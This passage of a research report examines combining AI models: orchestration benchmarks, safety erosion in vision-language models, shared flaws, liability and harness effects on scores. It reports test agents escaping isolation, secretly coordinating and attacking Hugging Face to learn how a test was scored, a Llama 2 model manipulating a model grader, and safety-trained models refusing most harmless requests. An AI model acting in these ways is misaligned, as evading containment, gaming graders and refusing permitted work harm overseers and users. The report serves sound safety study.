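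Sakana does not report how many tokens the systems used, so the comparison does not control for effort. The scores also come from different testers. Most of the single models' scores come from their developers or public leaderboards, and the software around a model can change its score a lot, as it did on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. For LiveCodeBench, Sakana fixed a fault in its testing software that had rejected some valid programs, but took the other models' scores from a different tester. For SciCode, it updated outdated software packages that had made valid solutions fail. These corrections are reasonable, but some of Fugu's advantage could come from differences in grading.

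In one experiment, agents tried to improve the training of a small language model, with equal time on the same hardware. Each ran 123 trials, which took about 14 hours on one GPU. The score was the small model's error in predicting text, so lower was better. Over three repetitions, Fugu-Ultra averaged 0.9774 and the best single model averaged 0.9781. This difference of 0.0007 is smaller than the standard deviation between repetitions, which was 0.0019 for Fugu-Ultra and 0.0011 for the other model. Sakana AI presents the result as an initial demonstration that orchestration can beat any individual frontier agent, but three repetitions are too few to support that.

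The difference was larger when the models had to write a program to work out the reading order of old Japanese letters, whose characters are scattered across the page. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with an expert's order, Fugu-Ultra's program scored 0.776 and the best single model's scored 0.642. All the models used the same kind of search, which repeatedly improved the best programs, but Sakana does not report whether they used the same number of tokens. The search seems to have tuned the programs on the same 25 pages used for the final scores, so the programs might do worse on new letters.

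Some of Sakana's individual examples look more like a new capability. One question was about the exact result of a situation in the game *Heroes of Might & Magic III*. Gemini got one of the game's numbers wrong, and GPT misapplied a rule. Gemini was then called a second time and combined the correct parts of both answers. In another case, GPT built a server and wrongly concluded that it worked, because an older process was responding to the test. Claude found the mistake, and GPT used that information to finish the job.

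In both cases, the system did more than choose between finished answers. But Sakana selected the examples and does not report whether Gemini, GPT or Claude could have succeeded alone with the same number of calls. For example, a single model could have corrected a misremembered number in a game through repeated attempts.

Sakana AI's launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, describes Fugu-Ultra as "shoulder-to-shoulder" with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview. Early users were less impressed, according to The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026). Ethan Mollick, an AI researcher, reported that his usual programming tests took 30 minutes and produced results that were fine but not as good as Fable's. Another user used up a five-hour allowance on one request for a game, which needed seven or eight rounds of repairs before it ran.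 Several people, however, thought Fugu was good at reviewing code.

In one user's comparison, by contrast, Fugu-Ultra cost less than Opus 4.8. It made a copy of the game *Crossy Road* in 22 minutes for $7.32, while Opus took 79 minutes and cost $37.85. The user preferred the Opus version. These reactions come from the first days after launch, and each concerns a handful of tasks at most, but they suggest that a higher benchmark score does not always lead to better work.

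### OpenRouter Fusion

OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, launched Fusion the same month. Thomas explains in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion* that Fusion sends a question to several models at once, each of which can search the web. A judge model compares their answers and lists where they agree, where they conflict and what each has missed. The model the customer called then uses this analysis to write the final answer.

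OpenRouter tested Fusion on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks. A model grades each report against about 39 criteria, covering its facts, breadth, presentation and sources. Opus 4.8 produced the final synthesis in all the combinations below.

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 45.4 |
| Opus 4.8 alone | 58.8 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 60.0 |
| Fable 5 alone | 65.3 |
| Opus 4.8 twice | 65.5 |
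| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 67.6 |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3 |
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | 69.0 |

The row for two runs of Opus is the most informative because it shows the effect of more work without a different model. This setup scored 6.7 points higher than Opus alone. Replacing the second run with GPT-5.5 added another 2.1 points. About three quarters of the gain from 58.8 to 67.6 therefore came from a second attempt and the synthesis, and a quarter from using a different model. Thomas similarly concludes that a meaningful part of the gain comes from synthesis.

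The two pairs can be compared reasonably fairly, since both used two research runs and the same model for the synthesis. But they were not matched on tokens or price, and Thomas gives no margin of error. The 2.1-point difference could be a real benefit of different models searching in different ways, but a repeat of the test might find a smaller difference.

Two runs of Opus beat Fable 5 by only 0.2 points, which is too little to conclude much from, especially because Fable's score covers only 93 of the 100 tasks (its filters blocked the other seven). OpenRouter also did not combine two runs of Fable, so nobody can tell how much of the rise from 65.3 to 69.0 came from adding GPT-5.5 rather than from the additional work.

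Repeated attempts help with broad research reports because, if one run finds a relevant study and another finds a relevant law, a synthesis can include both and satisfy more of the criteria. They often help less with programming tasks and proofs, because half of one solution may not fit with half of another. Thomas does not recommend Fusion as a direct replacement for programming models, and notes that DRACO has no long tasks of the kind at which Fable does best. A call that uses Fusion also often takes two to three times as long as an ordinary one.

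The evidence that Fusion lowers cost is stronger. A panel of Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose best member scored 60.3 alone, reached 64.7 after Opus combined their work. According to OpenRouter, this was close to Fable's score at half the cost. Describing the system as a panel of budget models is slightly misleading, because Opus wrote the synthesis. OpenRouter did not report results for a version with three runs of DeepSeek, which might have scored just as well.

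### Mixed teams and repeated attempts

Several other comparisons also cast doubt on the benefit of mixing models. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on the web research benchmark. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of only the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams scored 2.0 points higher, which the researchers mostly attribute to the stronger member.

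They also paired strong and weak models from the same company, with uneven results. Among Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers scored 42%, against 32% for a team of only strong models. With OpenAI's and Google's models, mixing strong and weak models in a centralised team made performance worse. In all three families, strong workers were more useful than a strong orchestrator. This is encouraging for developers who want a cheap model to coordinate expensive ones, but the experiment covered only one benchmark.

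Debate among models has a similar problem. Smit and colleagues (cited in Kim and colleagues) found that it does not reliably beat asking one model several times and taking its most common answer.

Teams of agents can also introduce new mistakes. Cemri and colleagues (2025) identified 14 ways in which such teams fail, and the people who classified the failures agreed closely with each other. The failures fall into three groups. The specification may be wrong, as when the biscuit assistant's orchestrator asks the vision model for the brand but not the ingredients. The parts may miscommunicate, as when the language model treats a partial list of ingredients as complete. Checking may also fail, as when nobody notices that the photograph was blurred. The classification is useful for finding faults, but it does not measure how often a single agent would have failed at the same tasks.

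Kim and colleagues measured some of these faults and found that a team's structure can reduce one kind while adding another. Single agents left out information they needed in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams. But coordination failures, such as misread messages or conflicting assignments, which a single agent can't have, occurred in 1.8% of cases for centralised teams and 12.4% for hybrid teams.

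### Sorting the results

The table classifies the main results. A higher average score counts as better accuracy, and as a new capability only if the researchers also show that the combined system solved problems that none of its parts solved alone.

| Result | Parts alone | Combination | Equal computing? | Type of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALM, sums with keys | Close to 0% for both | About 84% | No, but more would not help the parts | New capability |
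| AlphaGeometry | 14 of 30 for the program, or 18 with hand-written rules; no proofs from the language model alone | 25 of 30 | No, but the bare program had nothing left to derive | New capability |
| Two learned skills in one run | Usually at least 90% each, on their own tasks | At most 7.6% | Yes, one run each | No gain |
| Financial analysis, centralised team | 34.9% | 63.1% | Stated, but doubtful | Better accuracy |
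| Planning in Minecraft, best team | 56.8% | 34.6% | Stated, but doubtful | No gain |
| Fugu-Ultra, SWE-Bench Pro | 69.2%, 58.6% and 54.2% | 73.7% | Not reported | Better accuracy |
| Fugu-Ultra, MRCRv2 | 94.8%, 87.9% and 84.9% | 93.6% | Not reported | No gain |
| Fusion, Opus and GPT-5.5 | 58.8 and 60.0; Opus twice, 65.5 | 67.6 | Roughly, compared with Opus twice | Better accuracy, mostly from extra work |
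| Fusion, three cheaper models | 60.3, 53.7 and 43.1; Fable 5, 65.3 | 64.7 | No | Lower cost than Fable 5 |

These results cannot establish how often combinations gain new capabilities. Companies choose which benchmarks to publish, and researchers design tasks like the sums with keys so that a combination can succeed. A reliable estimate would need a large set of problems chosen in advance, with records of which ones each part solved when given as many attempts as the combination's budget allowed.

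In both clear cases of a new capability, one part of the system lacked something that more attempts could not supply. The larger model in CALM did not have the numbers, and AlphaGeometry's program could not add a point to a diagram. Claude, Gemini and GPT have no such gaps on most of the tests above, because each can attempt the whole task. Combining them may still help with problems at the limit of their abilities, but it takes a much more careful experiment to distinguish that benefit from the benefit of giving the best model another attempt.

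## Does combining models create new risks or reduce them?

CALM and AlphaGeometry gained new abilities because each of their parts supplied something the other lacked. A combination could gain a dangerous ability in the same way. Joining models can also weaken one model's safety training and make it unclear who should have caught a mistake. However, some researchers think systems made of separate parts are safer, because people have more places to inspect them and limit what they can do.

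### Harmless tools and a planner

Many narrow AI systems are fairly safe because they can do so little. A model that predicts the properties of molecules does not choose which molecules to examine, remember earlier results or plan further work. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that combining systems can remove these limits. In its example, one tool plans research, another predicts the properties of molecules and a third synthesises new chemicals. Together, the tools could repeatedly propose a compound, test it and use the result to choose the next one. Such a system might design dangerous compounds far beyond what any of the tools could design alone.

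Hammond and colleagues compare this with a standard reinforcement learning method. An "actor" chooses one action at a time without looking ahead, while a "critic" only estimates how well things are going. The two can learn to pursue long-term plans when they are trained together.

Multiplying the success rates for each stage of a project, as Kremer does, gives a rough idea of how much tests of separate tools could miss. Suppose a harmful project has three stages, and each of three tools completes its own stage 90% of the time and the other stages 10% of the time. One tool alone would finish the project 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.9% of the time. All three together would finish it 73% of the time if they lost nothing when passing work to each other. But errors add up over a long project, so a dangerous combination would also need a good way to detect and correct them.

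Systems with a planner and many narrow tools already exist for legitimate research. *Orchestrating Intelligence* describes Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. It is less clear whether this structure leads to the danger that Hammond and colleagues describe. They call their discussion "necessarily quite speculative", and it is the only part of their survey of risks without a case study. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) and *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) both found that components judged safe when tested alone can do harm together.

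How much risk comes from combining models depends on the models. If the planner is a general model that already knows a lot of chemistry, most of the danger may come from that model, and a careful test of it alone would reveal most of that danger. Testing models separately is least informative when each one is narrow and their skills are complementary. Even with a design for a compound, someone would still need materials, equipment and practical skill to make it.

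Hammond and colleagues also consider whether a group of systems could have a goal that none of its members has. They say a group has a goal only if assuming so helps to predict its behaviour. For example, it helps to assume that a termite colony is trying to build a mound. Similarly, a social network's moderation programs might together push users towards certain political views, even though each program is only supposed to increase activity or remove unwanted posts. An engineer could equally call this a side effect of rewarding activity. Either description would predict the same harm, so monitoring the network as a whole matters more than which description is used.

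### Refusals after a model gains vision

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, largely with text examples. If another developer later adds a vision encoder and trains the combined model on pictures, the refusals may become less reliable. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) reports that this happens even when the added training data is harmless, possibly because the training alters layers that are important for safety. It also reports that learning to use pictures and learning to refuse are different objectives, and that training a model for both at once often gives poor results.

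Freezing the language model would leave its answers to plain text unchanged, but the model might still refuse less often when a picture is attached. A connector could suppress refusals as Lee and colleagues' connectors suppressed written reasoning, though their study did not test this.

A model can also refuse harmful requests much less often when it has to answer in a different form. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, on the Asimov-2.0 benchmark, a vision-language model refused 45.7% of harmful requests when it answered questions about a picture but only 4.9% when it had to locate something in it. In a combined system, a robot or an orchestrator may use a vision model mainly to find objects, so a developer who had read only the refusal rate for questions would expect the model to refuse far more often than it does. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026)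 reports that refusals also depend on how software attaches the picture and on properties of the picture unrelated to the request.

A language model's old safety tests can miss changes in its behaviour after it is combined with a vision model. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained models on harmful data containing pictures. On a scale where higher scores mean worse behaviour, the original model scored close to zero. After the training, the score was about 71 on questions with pictures and about 41 on text-only tests. A developer who reused the original language model's text tests would have noticed a problem but underestimated it. Ordinary developers don't train on harmful data on purpose, so these scores don't measure how much damage combining models normally does.

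### Harmless text with a harmless picture

Some requests call for caution only when text and picture are considered together. In an example from *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a user sends a photograph of a railway track among trees and says that they are tired, that the place is beautiful and that they are thinking of lying down for a sleep. The remark and the photograph are each harmless alone, but together they describe a person about to sleep on the track. The paper reports that a model with its safety training intact warned the user of the danger.

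A text-only model could not have given that warning. The biscuit assistant is similar, since neither the guest's allergy nor the word "groundnut" is alarming by itself. Adding vision can therefore both weaken a model's refusals and let it recognise dangers it would otherwise miss.

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes two benchmarks for dangers that can arise from combining text and pictures. In SIUO, each text and picture is safe on its own, but the pair could lead to an unsafe answer. HoliSafe covers five combinations of safe and unsafe text and pictures, so a developer can check whether a model handles obvious dangers but misses those that arise only from the pair.

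A high score on such a benchmark does not always show that the model considered both. If every picture in the benchmark appears only with dangerous requests or only with harmless ones, a model can do well by looking at the picture and ignoring the text. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) describes a test that rules this out. It puts cases in groups of four:

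| | Request to describe something | Request to do something |
|---|---|---|
| Safe scene | Harmless | Harmless |
| Hazardous scene | Harmless | Unsafe |

The task is to rank the unsafe case as the riskiest of the four. A rule based only on the picture cannot distinguish between the two cases with a hazardous scene, so it picks the right one at most half the time. A rule based only on the request has the same problem with the two requests to do something. The researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, on a vision-language model's internal results, and it ranked the unsafe case first in 95.8% of groups. The internal results therefore contained the necessary information about both the scene and the request. But a model can have this information and still give a dangerous answer, so the probe's score does not measure safe behaviour.

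Training one model on everything does not automatically solve the problem. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), a safety benchmark for unified models, also includes pairs of a picture and a question that are each harmless but imply harm when combined.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to train the combined model on examples of when to refuse, but a model trained this way can learn to refuse far too much, as the table shows.

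| Model and remedy | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model asked to locate things, with safety fine-tuning | Harmful requests refused | 4.9% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, with VLGuard training | Harmless requests refused | 21.0% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, with Think-in-Safety training | Harmless requests refused | 21.0% | 64.0% |
| VLA-Adapter, a robot model, with examples of refusal | Unsafe tasks completed | 22% | 1% |

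The first row comes from *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, where the training data included no examples from Asimov-2.0. The fine-tuned models refused at most 5.3% of harmless requests similar to their training data. Even that rate could be a nuisance when harmful requests are rare. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were harmful, a model that refused 68.9% of the harmful ones and 5.3% of the rest would refuse about 7 harmful requests and 52 harmless ones.

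The two Qwen rows are results by Rong and colleagues, which the same study cites for comparison. They come from MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests chosen to test whether a model is too cautious. A model that refuses 95% of these requests would probably score well on a test containing only harmful requests, but few people would want to use the model.

*Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring each response for both safety and helpfulness. A response counts as a success only if it scores 3 for safety and at least 2 for helpfulness. Separate averages could hide how often a model achieves both. If 90% of its answers were safe and 90% were helpful, as few as 80% could be both.

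Other remedies address the combination itself. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* recommends merging weights, which in its simplest form means averaging the weights of two versions of the same network, such as one trained to use pictures and one trained for safety. The study found that merging reduced the loss of safety while keeping the model helpful. *SafeGRPO* (2025) describes a method in which a model separately rates the picture, the text and their combination from 0 to 10. The photograph of the railway track and the remark about sleep could then each get a high rating while the pair got a low one.

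The robot results in the last row of the table come from *HazardArena* (2026), which pairs each unsafe task with a very similar safe one. After training on equal numbers of safe demonstrations and examples of refusal, the robot model VLA-Adapter almost stopped completing unsafe tasks and still completed the safe ones. The remaining failures were mostly in pairs where the scene and the movement were nearly identical, including a task that involved handing something to a baby. Obvious hazards, such as putting an object into an electrical outlet, caused far fewer failures. The model had probably learned what many dangerous tasks look like more than why they are dangerous.

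### When each part passed its own test

A combined system can also fail when each part works as its makers intended. Hammond and colleagues simulated two cars on a two-lane road with an ambulance approaching from behind. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which require drivers to move to the right, and another on Indian rules, which require them to move to the left. A separate vision model described the scene to both, and each then chose a move. In 31 of 40 runs (77.5%), their moves blocked the ambulance. When the researchers used GPT-3.5 without this specialised training, the cars blocked the ambulance in only 2 of 40 runs (5%).

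The researchers built the conflict into the training, so 77.5% is not an estimate of how often real cars would block an ambulance. They also call the experiment simple, since it has no complex sensors and only a few possible moves. But it shows how specialisation can create a failure that testing either model alone would miss. Each developer could show that its model had followed the correct rules for the country it was trained for.

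When companies divide work like this, each can blame another. The company that sells an app may claim that the model was faulty, while the model's developer claims that the app used it badly. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment. Such disputes are often hard to settle because companies can see little of the supply chain beyond the firms they have contracts with, a limit that *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls the "accountability horizon". According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), companies often know about risks but do not pass this knowledge on, most likely because of commercial confidentiality.

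Written instructions can cause the same difficulty even with only one model. Several companies in a chain may each add instructions to a model's prompt, and *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each company can see only what it wrote. If the model starts treating a group of people unfairly, a company cannot tell whether the cause is its own instructions, someone else's, or a combination of the two, each of which might be harmless alone.

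Legal rules can ensure that somebody pays without settling who made the mistake. The EU's revised product liability rules make the manufacturers of the component and of the finished product jointly and severally liable, so either may have to pay the full amount (Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, 2026). Hammond and colleagues note that liability often depends on someone having failed to take reasonable care. If neither the developer nor the user could reasonably have expected a harm, perhaps neither would be liable, and a rule for dividing liability would not help. The courts are still working on such questions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) names *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation* as a case testing how to hold companies accountable for what their models and agents do.

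*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Suppose the vision model skips a blurred word on a label, and the biscuit assistant therefore tells a guest with an allergy that the biscuits are safe. The vision model's developer may have known that blurred labels cause such errors. The app's developer chose to use the model for allergy warnings, and could most easily have prevented the harm by having the app ask for a sharper photograph. Under this proposal, both would bear some responsibility. If the vision model's developer had published the model's error rate for blurred labels, more of the responsibility would fall on the app's developer.

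### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the cybersecurity skills of tens of thousands of agents. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve in the permitted way.

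The agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided the work among themselves. One agent became a coordinator and handed out about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others. The investigators think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. They based this judgement on the records, not on a comparison with a single agent given the same amount of computing.

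The Hugging Face incident hardly involved a combination of specialised models, by the definition used for other combinations. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise describes the incident as driven primarily by one internal model. Copies of the same model shared weights, so they had the same underlying skills but differed in what they had seen, their tasks and their remaining budget. Imas and colleagues' model predicts gains from dividing work even among identical workers like these.

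The incident is therefore strong evidence about coordination but weak evidence about what happens when a developer joins, say, a vision model to a language model. OpenAI had intended the agents to be separate, so in either case a developer cannot assume that parts will communicate only through the connections it designed.

### The safety case for separate parts

Drexler argues in *Orchestrating Intelligence* that a system of specialised parts with defined interfaces is easier to control than one large model. People can isolate a dangerous ability in one part, monitor who uses it and limit what it receives. They can also have models from different developers check each other's work.

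Drexler would limit the orchestrator too. It mainly needs to know what to ask for, so its developers could filter dangerous knowledge out of its training data and give it selective access to outside sources. For instance, an orchestrator could manage a chemistry project without knowing much chemistry, and a separate program could block certain requests to the chemistry model. Drexler thinks this replaces the problem of preventing deception by one large system with the more manageable problem of controlling how information moves between parts.

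*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) bases a similar argument on software engineering. Engineers divide a large program into modules so that they can test each one separately and, in some cases, prove that it is correct. They also follow the principle of least privilege, giving each module only the access it needs. In the biscuit assistant, the vision model needs the photograph but not the user's contacts, and the speech generator needs only a sentence. If someone tampers with the speech generator, it can't leak the photograph, because it never receives it.

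El-Mhamdi and colleagues also argue that large general models are harder to defend. Developers often protect a model from malicious training data by removing examples that look unusual, but this gets harder as the number of dimensions grows. If honest examples vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and each example has only one measurement, a malicious value of 5 stands out. With 10,000 independent measurements, honest examples typically lie about √10,000 = 100 from the centre. Adding 5 in one further direction raises that distance only to √(10,000 + 25), or about 100.1, so the malicious example looks ordinary. General models also train on very mixed data from the web, where unusual but honest examples are common.

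El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge a statistical argument on the other side. Stein's paradox shows that someone estimating three or more quantities can lower the total expected error by using all the data together, even if the quantities are unrelated. They reply that this leaves out the cost of computing and assumes that all the data is safe to learn from. Both points are fair, but the second only helps specialised models whose developers use cleaner data.

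Their definition of "general" also limits what the argument can support. They call a system general if outside users can ask it to do many kinds of task, regardless of how its developers built it. An assistant with a hundred narrow modules and a capable orchestrator is therefore general. Even if its modules are easy to test and restrict, the assistant as a whole may be open to much the same misuse as one large model.

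Two of the paper's own concessions are more serious. One is that a module with very little access can still be dangerous if people or other parts of the system act on its output without checking it. For example, the biscuit assistant's speech generator could wrongly say "these are safe to eat" without having access to anything. Least privilege limits how far a fault can spread, but it can't prevent the worst harm from this assistant, because the assistant is supposed to be able to say that sentence.

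The other concession is that machine-learning systems are hard to specify precisely. The paper's example of a good module is SHA-256, a small mathematical procedure that experts have studied for decades. Nobody can define reading a crumpled label correctly with the same exactness, so a developer can measure how often a vision model fails but can't prove that it won't. Passing a separate test is also weaker evidence that a learned part will work in a larger system, as the failed replacements in *When Skills Fail to Compose* showed.

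### Pressure to remove the limits

Even if restricted parts are safer, developers may not keep them restricted. The writer Gwern Branwen has argued that AI tools, which only provide information or suggestions, tend to lose out to agents that act for themselves. One reason is that agents don't have to wait for people. A system that takes one minute for each step and then waits nine minutes for a person's approval completes 6 steps an hour, but without the wait it would complete 60. An agent may also learn faster than a tool because it can choose for itself which experiments to run and which data to collect. Hammond and colleagues similarly expect agents that act and adapt by themselves to have competitive advantages over systems that keep a person involved.

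A system can act for itself and still consist of restricted parts, so this does not refute Drexler directly. An orchestrator might book a whole trip without asking anyone while its payment module rejects any amount above $500. But the argument does suggest that such restrictions are less likely to last. Every limit occasionally blocks something useful, and a company whose competitor has dropped the limit will be tempted to drop it too. The temptation should be weakest where mistakes are expensive. A developer that could face a $200,000 claim for a wrong allergy warning has good reason to keep a check that takes a few seconds.

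Agents may also get around limits that developers want to keep. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents began to communicate through a store of software packages that the company had provided for another purpose. Drexler's proposal to control how information moves between parts assumes that developers know every route it can take, which OpenAI's developers did not. A small vision model that only reads labels would be much easier to contain than these agents, which were highly capable and looking for ways around a test.

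### If models stop exchanging text

Drexler's safety argument depends on people being able to inspect the interfaces between models. However, he also expects models to stop exchanging text and send each other vectors, which are lists of numbers like those that connectors produce. This would preserve more information between parts but make the interfaces much harder to inspect. BLIP-2's connector, for example, reduces each picture to 24,576 numbers. Nobody could tell by looking at those numbers that something important was missing, as a person can when reading "vegetable oil" in a text message.

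Software can partly read the numbers. Developers could place probes like the one described above between the parts of a system, and they could control which parts may exchange vectors. However, a probe detects only what its developers trained it to detect, while a person reading text may notice a problem that nobody had thought of.

Text can also be hard to check, especially in large amounts. Wijk and colleagues found many of the agents' messages and notes difficult to understand without a lot of context. They depended on AI agents to search the records, which took about $400,000 worth of computing in six days and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. A person can check the messages if the parts of a system exchange a few sentences per task, but people will have to rely on another model to read tens of thousands of them. The safety of the system then depends partly on that model.

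### Flaws that several parts share

Drexler suggests having diverse models check each other, which works best if they make different mistakes. Suppose one model overlooks 10% of dangerous requests, and a second model that checks the first also overlooks 10%. If their mistakes are independent, both overlook the same request only 1% of the time. Now suppose both are built on the same foundation model and inherited a flaw from it that makes them overlook the same 8% of requests. Each still overlooks 10% when tested alone, but together they overlook slightly more than 8%. The second model now catches only about a fifth of the dangerous requests that the first overlooks, compared with 90% when their mistakes were independent.

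Many models share an origin because developers often start from the same few models. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) warns that a flaw in an update to a GPT model could affect many products built on it. Even different models can share weaknesses. In Chen's maths test, every model failed some of the same problems, but those problems may simply have been very hard, so the test does not show how much a common origin adds to the risk of shared failures.

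*HazardArena* gives a more direct example, from work on robots. It tests both refusal training and a safety layer that uses a vision-language model to judge the robot's actions while it is working. The paper reports that this layer has the same blind spots as vision-language models in general. But the layer failed in different cases from the refusal training, so a developer could gain something by using both.

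The investigation of the Hugging Face incident had a similar weakness. The agents that analysed the records were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose records it was reading. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed. They checked samples of its work themselves, which gives some protection that a fully automated check would lack.

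A model may also learn to exploit the model that checks it. In a small experiment by Hammond and colleagues, a version of Llama 2 wrote film reviews that were then scored. Its training data included text about manipulating language models. When the researchers told it that another language model would score the reviews, it successfully manipulated the score about 4% of the time. It never tried when they told it that people would do the scoring. Llama 2 is old and the researchers chose the training data to make this possible, so the 4% figure is weak evidence about current products. But the experiment does show that adding a second model as a safeguard can also create a new weakness.

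Developers can reduce these problems by choosing a checker from another company, using ordinary software for anything it can verify exactly, and having people examine a random sample. Specialists fine-tuned from one foundation model are likely to share its flaws, so a developer who wants the models to check each other may have to pay for at least one with a different origin. This gives up some of the savings from building them all on the same model.

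## How should forecasts and safety tests account for combinations?

Forecasts and safety tests usually start from one model's score in one harness, with a limit on computing. If somebody later puts the model in better software, gives it more computing or adds a second model with different skills, the resulting system may do much more than the one tested. The difference can be large even without a second model, as it was with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

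### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested Astra in two main harnesses. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models and leaves each model to keep its own notes. Its Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. This harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary.

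ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. The table shows four of the six reasoning settings, which control how much Astra thinks before it acts. Costs are rounded to the nearest $1,000.

| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
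| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

More computing can't explain the gap, because the adapter runs cost less at every setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no extra reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points.

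OpenAI had described the likely reason in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which examines an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its explanation fits what ARC Prize later measured with Astra.

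ARC Prize concludes that the Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the adapter measures what a model can do with the features its maker built for it. It will report results from both from now on. ARC Prize calls Astra's results a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI), partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

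It is easy to compare the two kinds of score by mistake. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

The gap matters to anyone who tests combinations, although it isn't evidence about the effect of combining different models. Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses, and no other model supplied a skill that Astra lacked. Suppose a developer joins Astra to a small planning model, runs the pair in a harness that keeps Astra's reasoning, and compares the result with Astra alone in the Standard harness. The developer could credit the planner with about 37 points that came from better memory. To avoid this, the developer should also test the best single model in the best available harness.

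Other comparisons show that a harness can matter a lot, but that the gains are hard to interpret. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites an older test in which GPT-4o solved 21.5% of hard tasks in a harness made for the benchmark and 6.7% in a general-purpose one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models built harnesses for the weaker GPT-5.4-mini and raised its scores a lot. The best of these harnesses turned regularities in the benchmark into explicit rules, so some of the gain would probably vanish on tasks without those regularities.

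*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compares four versions of an agent on ARC-AGI-3 and finds that versions with higher average scores also had higher average costs. The extra spending may have caused the better scores, or it may have resulted from them, since an agent that reaches a new level can keep playing and spending.

### Scores that depend on the budget

Testers can also underestimate a model by stopping it too early. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests with very different token budgets. About 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only when a model had at least 10 million tokens. No model with fewer than 30 million tokens completed one longer exercise, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

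AISI also estimates time horizons, here the length of task (in human working time) that a model has an 80% chance of completing. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the current frontier's horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. It also made the trend among models from the past year about 60% steeper. If horizons doubled every five months at the smaller budget, they would double about every three months at the larger one. A forecaster who tested models only at the smaller budget would therefore underestimate both their current capability and the speed of progress.

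More computation does not help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI finds the largest gains on tasks where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program.

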